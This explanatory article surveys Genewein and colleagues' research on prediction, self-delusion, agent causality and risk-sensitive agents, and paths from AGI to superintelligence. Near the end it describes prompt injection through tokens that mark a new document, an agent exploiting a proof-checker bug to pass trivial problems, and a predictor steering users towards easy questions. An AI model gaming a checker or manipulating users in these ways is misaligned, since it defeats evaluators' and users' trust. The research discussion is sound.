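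Douglas and colleagues add a second failure, in which the confounder is the player's skill. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. A model is trained on random players and then asked to play like a winner. Only a third of the winners in its training data began with a diamond, because most random players who start that way choose a heart later. The model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, although if it had started with a diamond, it would have chosen diamonds on both remaining turns and won.

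Retraining the model on the games it wins gradually fixes this. The share of first-turn diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, with the odds doubling each time. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy as long as the first model gives every action a nonzero probability. They did not test full-scale language models.

### Tests on language models

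If they are right, language models should lose the habit as developers train them on the results of their own actions. The tests so far give mixed support.

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), which Genewein co-wrote, is an early benchmark of how well models imitate demonstrations in context. It gave models of that time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, up to 512 complete expert games or episodes in the prompt and had them play. The models rarely reached the expert's level, and extra demonstrations often made little difference. These results are of little use for studying self-delusion because the benchmark does not isolate it from other reasons for playing badly.

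Bandit problems provide a closer example. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) prompted Google's Gemma 2 models with histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. For histories with up to ten repetitions, reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning and rewards cut the rate from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high after many repetitions. This is roughly the pattern that Douglas and colleagues predict.

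Without such training, the 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time. This is some evidence against the view that size cannot help, though a larger model may simply make better use of the prompt's description of the player as a bandit algorithm that is still trying things out.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that making models larger did not stop earlier errors from leading to later ones. The models received a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as the words came up one per turn. The researchers edited the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a clean history but still got worse after a faulty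 one.

Nothing about the task is hidden in this test, so the errors cannot mislead the model about the world. They look more like evidence about the player, as in the card game, because a transcript full of mistakes suggests that its author makes mistakes. The difficulty of the step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, which only goes up by one each turn, remains reliable where the running total fails.

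Earlier mistakes did not make Qwen3 models less accurate when they reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of producing a likely continuation. They also note that the models do not refer to their earlier answers when they reason. This may be enough to explain the result, since deleting the earlier turns helped ordinary models too.

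The closest match to the box problem is a Google DeepMind test by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), described in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Models chose between two latitudes for a city and then chose again, with their first answer either visible or hidden. The first answer came from the model, so seeing it again adds no information about the city. With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes. With the answer visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change answers they could see, although developers routinely train such models on their own outputs.

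The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. This result does not fit the theory so easily, because if models mistake their own words for those of a better-informed author, naming a different author should not remove the effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models have a drive for consistency with their own choices.

A defender of the causal account could answer that a language model of similar size is not a better-informed author, and that people in human text who have just given an answer usually had a reason for it. Distinguishing the two accounts would require a version where the prompt attributes the same answer to someone who knows the city.

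## Safety problems traced to prediction, and Genewein's views on advanced AI

Hidden causes can mislead both an agent and the people who study it. An agent that always succeeds may be responding to its goal or to something that merely accompanies the goal, and a recording of its behaviour looks the same in both cases. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues propose experiments in which analysts change something in the agent's surroundings and record whether its behaviour changes.

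### Testing what drives an agent

One of their six examples is a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. Agent A learned in mazes where the pill was always on the left if the floor was sand and on the right if it was grass. Agent B learned in mazes with all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes that follow A's pattern, both agents reach the pill about 99% of the time.

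Agent A may head for the pill, or it may look at the floor and turn accordingly. More recordings of the same mazes cannot show which, because the agent would make the same turns either way.

The researchers therefore moved the pill at random and left the floor alone. When they put the pill on the left, agent B still went left 99.6% of the time, but agent A did so only 53.6% of the time. The floor now pointed towards the pill in only half the mazes, and A was following the floor. When the researchers changed the floor instead, A's choice followed it in about 99% of runs, while B went each way about half the time. (The paper's results have A going left on grass, although its text says that A learned to go right on grass, so the floor labels seem to be swapped.)

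Moving the pill is enough to show that something else guides agent A. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what it is can be much harder. Here they already knew about the floor cue because they had built it into the maze. In another of their examples, an agent that seems to remember a cue may have stored it in its surroundings, for instance by standing on one side of a corridor. Only changing those surroundings partway through a run can reveal this.

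### Risk and ambiguity

An agent can pursue the right goal and still be unsafe if it ignores its own uncertainty. Memory-based meta-learning for reward produces Bayes-optimal agents, which maximize expected reward. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) that such agents are neutral towards both risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are uncertain.

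Their examples use boxes of ten marbles, from which the agent draws one. A green marble is worth 1, a red one −1 and a white one 0. A box of white marbles always yields 0, while a box with five green and five red yields 0 on average, with a variance of 1. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them. If a box contains blue marbles of unknown value, the agent needs a prior over that value and then acts as if the prior were established fact.

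Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments, which the paper discusses, suggest that people need more caution than a pessimistic prior provides, though a Bayesian might argue that such a prior is enough. Suppose people can bet on drawing green from a box with five green and five red marbles, or from a box with ten green and red marbles in unknown proportions. Many choose the known box, as if they thought green was in the minority in the other one. If they then bet on red, they should choose the unknown box if they hold that belief, but they still choose the known one.

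No single prior explains both choices, but a set of priors can if people judge each bet by its worst case. If the share of green could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour from the unknown box has at worst a 30% chance of winning, compared with 50% from the known box. Some theorists still consider this irrational, while others think it is no more rational to act confidently on a made-up prior.

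To train agents that care about risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues rig the training environment. After each action, the simulator draws several possible outcomes and picks one according to how much the agent values it. In the limit of many draws, the probability of outcome o after action a becomes

P′(o | a) ∝ P(o | a) · e^(βV(o))

where V(o) is the agent's current estimate of the outcome's value. If β is negative, bad outcomes come up more often than they should. With β = −0.5, the box of five green and five red marbles yields red in 73% of draws, so its average falls from 0 to −0.46. For small β, the new average is roughly the old one plus β times the variance, which here gives −0.5. The white box has only one outcome, so it still pays 0, and the agent learns to prefer it.

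In choices like these, the agent behaves the same way whether it is described as cautious or misinformed. One could object that "misinformed" is more accurate, because the agent expects bad luck that the real environment does not contain.

The researchers tested their agents on all 66 possible mixtures of ten red, white and green marbles, with a white box as the alternative. At β = −1, the agents mostly chose the white box. They gambled more as β rose, especially when the rewards varied most. They were not perfectly neutral even at β = 0, and the researchers suspect this is a side effect of the training algorithm.

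Ambiguity requires a different change, because the agent must first recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. The researchers separately trained 20 agents on boxes of red, white and green marbles. The agents came to agree on the value of familiar boxes but disagreed about boxes with a new colour, because their training had not determined its value. A second-level agent then received only the average and spread of the 20 valuations. The researchers trained it on boxes that could also contain blue marbles and tested it on boxes with yellow ones, which no agent had seen before.

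The second-level agent avoided boxes with many yellow marbles when blue marbles had been worth -1 in training, and sought those boxes out when blue marbles had been worth 1. It had learned from the blue marbles how to treat disagreement in general. The pattern also held in a small grid-world where the agent walked around collecting marbles, though there the second-level agent saw the individual valuations. The cautious version collected slightly fewer good marbles because it steered around the unfamiliar ones.

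A new colour is only mildly novel, so these experiments don't show whether the method would work in an entirely new situation. The agent's attitude also depends on which unfamiliar things developers include in its training.

Two related papers reach similar goals by other means. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) changes the learning rule so that overestimating reward affects the agent's valuations differently from underestimating it. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein et al., 2022) shows that a common training penalty for straying from a default behaviour also protects the agent against an imagined opponent who can alter its rewards within limits.

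### When earlier context stops counting

Ordinary documents often change topic without warning, so a good text predictor has to detect when earlier context no longer applies. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, using coins that someone may replace at any moment without notice.

Suppose a coin comes up heads 20 times and then tails three times. A predictor that assumes a single coin of unknown bias still gives heads a probability of 21/25, or 84%, on the next flip. Now suppose there was a 1 in 50 chance that someone replaced the coin just before the tails. A new coin of unknown bias would give three tails with probability 1/4, while the old one, after 20 heads, would do so with probability about 1/2,000. Replacement is now about ten times as likely as no replacement, and the probability of heads on the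 next flip drops to 26%.

The researchers trained networks on sequences with hidden replacements of this kind. In one version, the coin changed at the midpoint with probability 1/2. Each half could then change at its own midpoint with the same probability, and so on. An efficient algorithm can compute the exact Bayesian mixture for this rule, and an LSTM predicted as well as that algorithm over 10,000 sequences of 256 flips. Transformers and simpler recurrent networks also learned to approximate the ideal predictors.

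This ability may make models vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in something the model reads, such as a web page, to make it abandon its instructions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 paper for the suggestion that this vulnerability may be unavoidable for optimal predictors trained on such changing data. If a few tokens can show that a new document has begun, an attacker can include them in the injected text.

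The coin example suggests a limit to the argument. If the chance of a replacement had been one in a million, the forecast would have stayed at 84%. Developers could therefore, in principle, train a model on many examples in which its instructions still apply whatever text follows. The model could then ignore injected text and still predict that data optimally. But users also need to be able to change the subject, so the model would have to learn whose text can end the current task, and attackers would try to imitate that text.

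### Prompts as evidence

The Bayesian account also implies limits on what a model's legitimate users can do with a prompt. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence that makes a trained predictor give more weight to some of its hypotheses, and ask which tasks the predictor can perform optimally with a well-chosen prompt.

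A predictor trained on coins of every bias can be prompted to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. After a prompt of three tails, it correctly gives heads a (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20% chance, but a single head then raises its forecast to 33%. After a prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads, it also forecasts 20%, and another head raises this only to 20.8%. With a long enough prompt, an ideal predictor can get arbitrarily close to optimal performance on any single task in its training mixture.

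It often cannot do so when the target is itself a mixture. Suppose the coin is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. After six heads and four tails, the 80% bias is 16 times as likely as the 20% bias, so the best forecast for heads is 76%. The original predictor also gives weight to every bias in between, and its forecast is 7/12, or 58%. Adding flips to the prompt concentrates its probability around one bias, so no sequence of flips can leave it divided between 20% and 80% with nothing in between.

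Prompts also fail on tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture. Predicting a coin whose exact bias never came up in training is not such a task, because the predictor has learned to handle coins of every bias. It is hard to say which tasks are new for large language models, because nobody can write down their training mixture.

Genewein and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers and LSTMs. They tried every possible prompt of six flips, and none gave optimal predictions, even for the single coin. Soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that training adjusts and that need not match any real token, worked better. Six soft tokens were enough for optimal predictions on the single coin, but even 25 were not enough on the two-coin mixture. Retraining all the network's weights did produce optimal predictions on the mixture.

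However, soft prompts do more than supply evidence. They made even an untrained transformer, which has no learned hypotheses to choose from, predict the two-coin mixture fairly well. The theory therefore doesn't fully cover soft prompts, and their limits have to be found by experiment.

For ordinary text, the result implies that a developer's system prompt can only bring out behaviour that training has already made available. The same holds for an attacker's prompt, so what a model learned in training limits the damage that a malicious prompt can do, at least to the extent that the model resembles the ideal predictor.

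### Superintelligence and the limits of prediction

*From AGI to ASI* examines how far systems built on prediction could go. Its 14 authors, who include Hutter and Legg, published it in June 2026 and have since revised it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything. As a rough standard, an ASI would do better on a problem in a year or less than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts would in ten years with the technology of 2010.

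Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel:

- **Scaling:** developers continue to increase computing power, model size and data.
- **New paradigms:** researchers find different architectures or ways of learning.
- **Groups of agents:** many AGIs together achieve what no single one could.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.

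Only scaling has a long enough record to extrapolate from. The authors estimate that hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, that investment in it grows 2.5-fold and that algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together and rounded down, this is a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. Even if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall about fourfold a year, and one that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They also list seven bottlenecks:

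| Bottleneck | Why progress might slow | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data run out | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resource demand | Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
| Neural paradigm | Large pretrained networks may not be enough for AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of AI researchers |
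| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts may not form new ones | Groups of agents, or learning by interaction |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody has a good test of general ability beyond the human level | Tests and feedback produced with AI's help |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

The authors do not rank these and leave open how severe each one is. They seem least worried about research getting harder. Keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but at the growth rate the authors estimate, the same money could run 18 times as many AI researchers after a little over a year. Those researchers would still have to wait for physical experiments.

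Whether the neural paradigm is enough depends partly on the theory of prediction. *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, as the theoretical upper limit. AIXI predicts the consequences of its actions by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions it expects to lead to the most reward. No agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments when simpler environments are given more weight. AIXI is uncomputable, so real systems can only approximate it.

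The argument for the present approach starts from theoretical work suggesting that AIXI's predictor could account for most of its capability. Training on log-loss could in principle bring a network close to the universal predictor, as the experiments with random programs were meant to show. Training on internet text would then be a limited version of the same process, and developers could add planning. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the approach might reach ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

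The argument relies on the same assumptions about capacity and training as the 2019 derivation. It also moves quickly from prediction to action, the step where self-delusion arises. AIXI treats its own actions as choices and learns from their results, while a model trained on text learns from other people's actions. The paper itself lists as an open research problem the question of when such second-hand experience is enough for learning to act.

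They also list flaws that might require major changes to the paradigm:

- Models hallucinate, in part because training text has no labels to show how uncertain each statement is.
- They are vulnerable to prompt injection.
- They handle risk and ambiguity poorly because they cannot properly express or reason about what they don't know.
- They can delude themselves when they learn to act from recordings of others.
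- They may be unable to form new concepts, which is the abstraction barrier.

According to *From AGI to ASI*, extensions of the paradigm have eased all of these flaws to some degree in newer models. The paper gives no measurements and leaves open whether the trend will continue. This improvement would be expected if the flaws come from the training data and developers keep adding better data, such as the results of a model's own actions. It would also be compatible with part of the problem remaining whatever extensions are added.

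Even a system that only answers questions could cause trouble. If its goal is to make its future predictions accurate, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable, for example by steering users towards questions with easy answers. This concern arises when developers train a system on outcomes that its own answers have influenced, but not when they train it on a fixed collection of text, which its predictions cannot change.

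The evaluation problem connects capabilities most directly to safety. When many capable agents try hard to pass an automatic test, they tend to find its faults. Genewein and colleagues recount a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

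AI monitors might therefore help, provided they can resist persuasion and collusion. But someone has to check the monitors too, and human experts may no longer be able to judge the work. The authors call ensuring that systems remain safe and aligned as they surpass human ability a significant open problem.

In their forecasts, they set that problem aside by assuming that researchers will solve alignment well enough. They say this is "by no means a given" and that they assume it to concentrate on technology. On that basis, and with low confidence, they think AI is more likely to level off before AGI, or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI, than to stop at the human level. They say the possibility of reaching ASI within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed".
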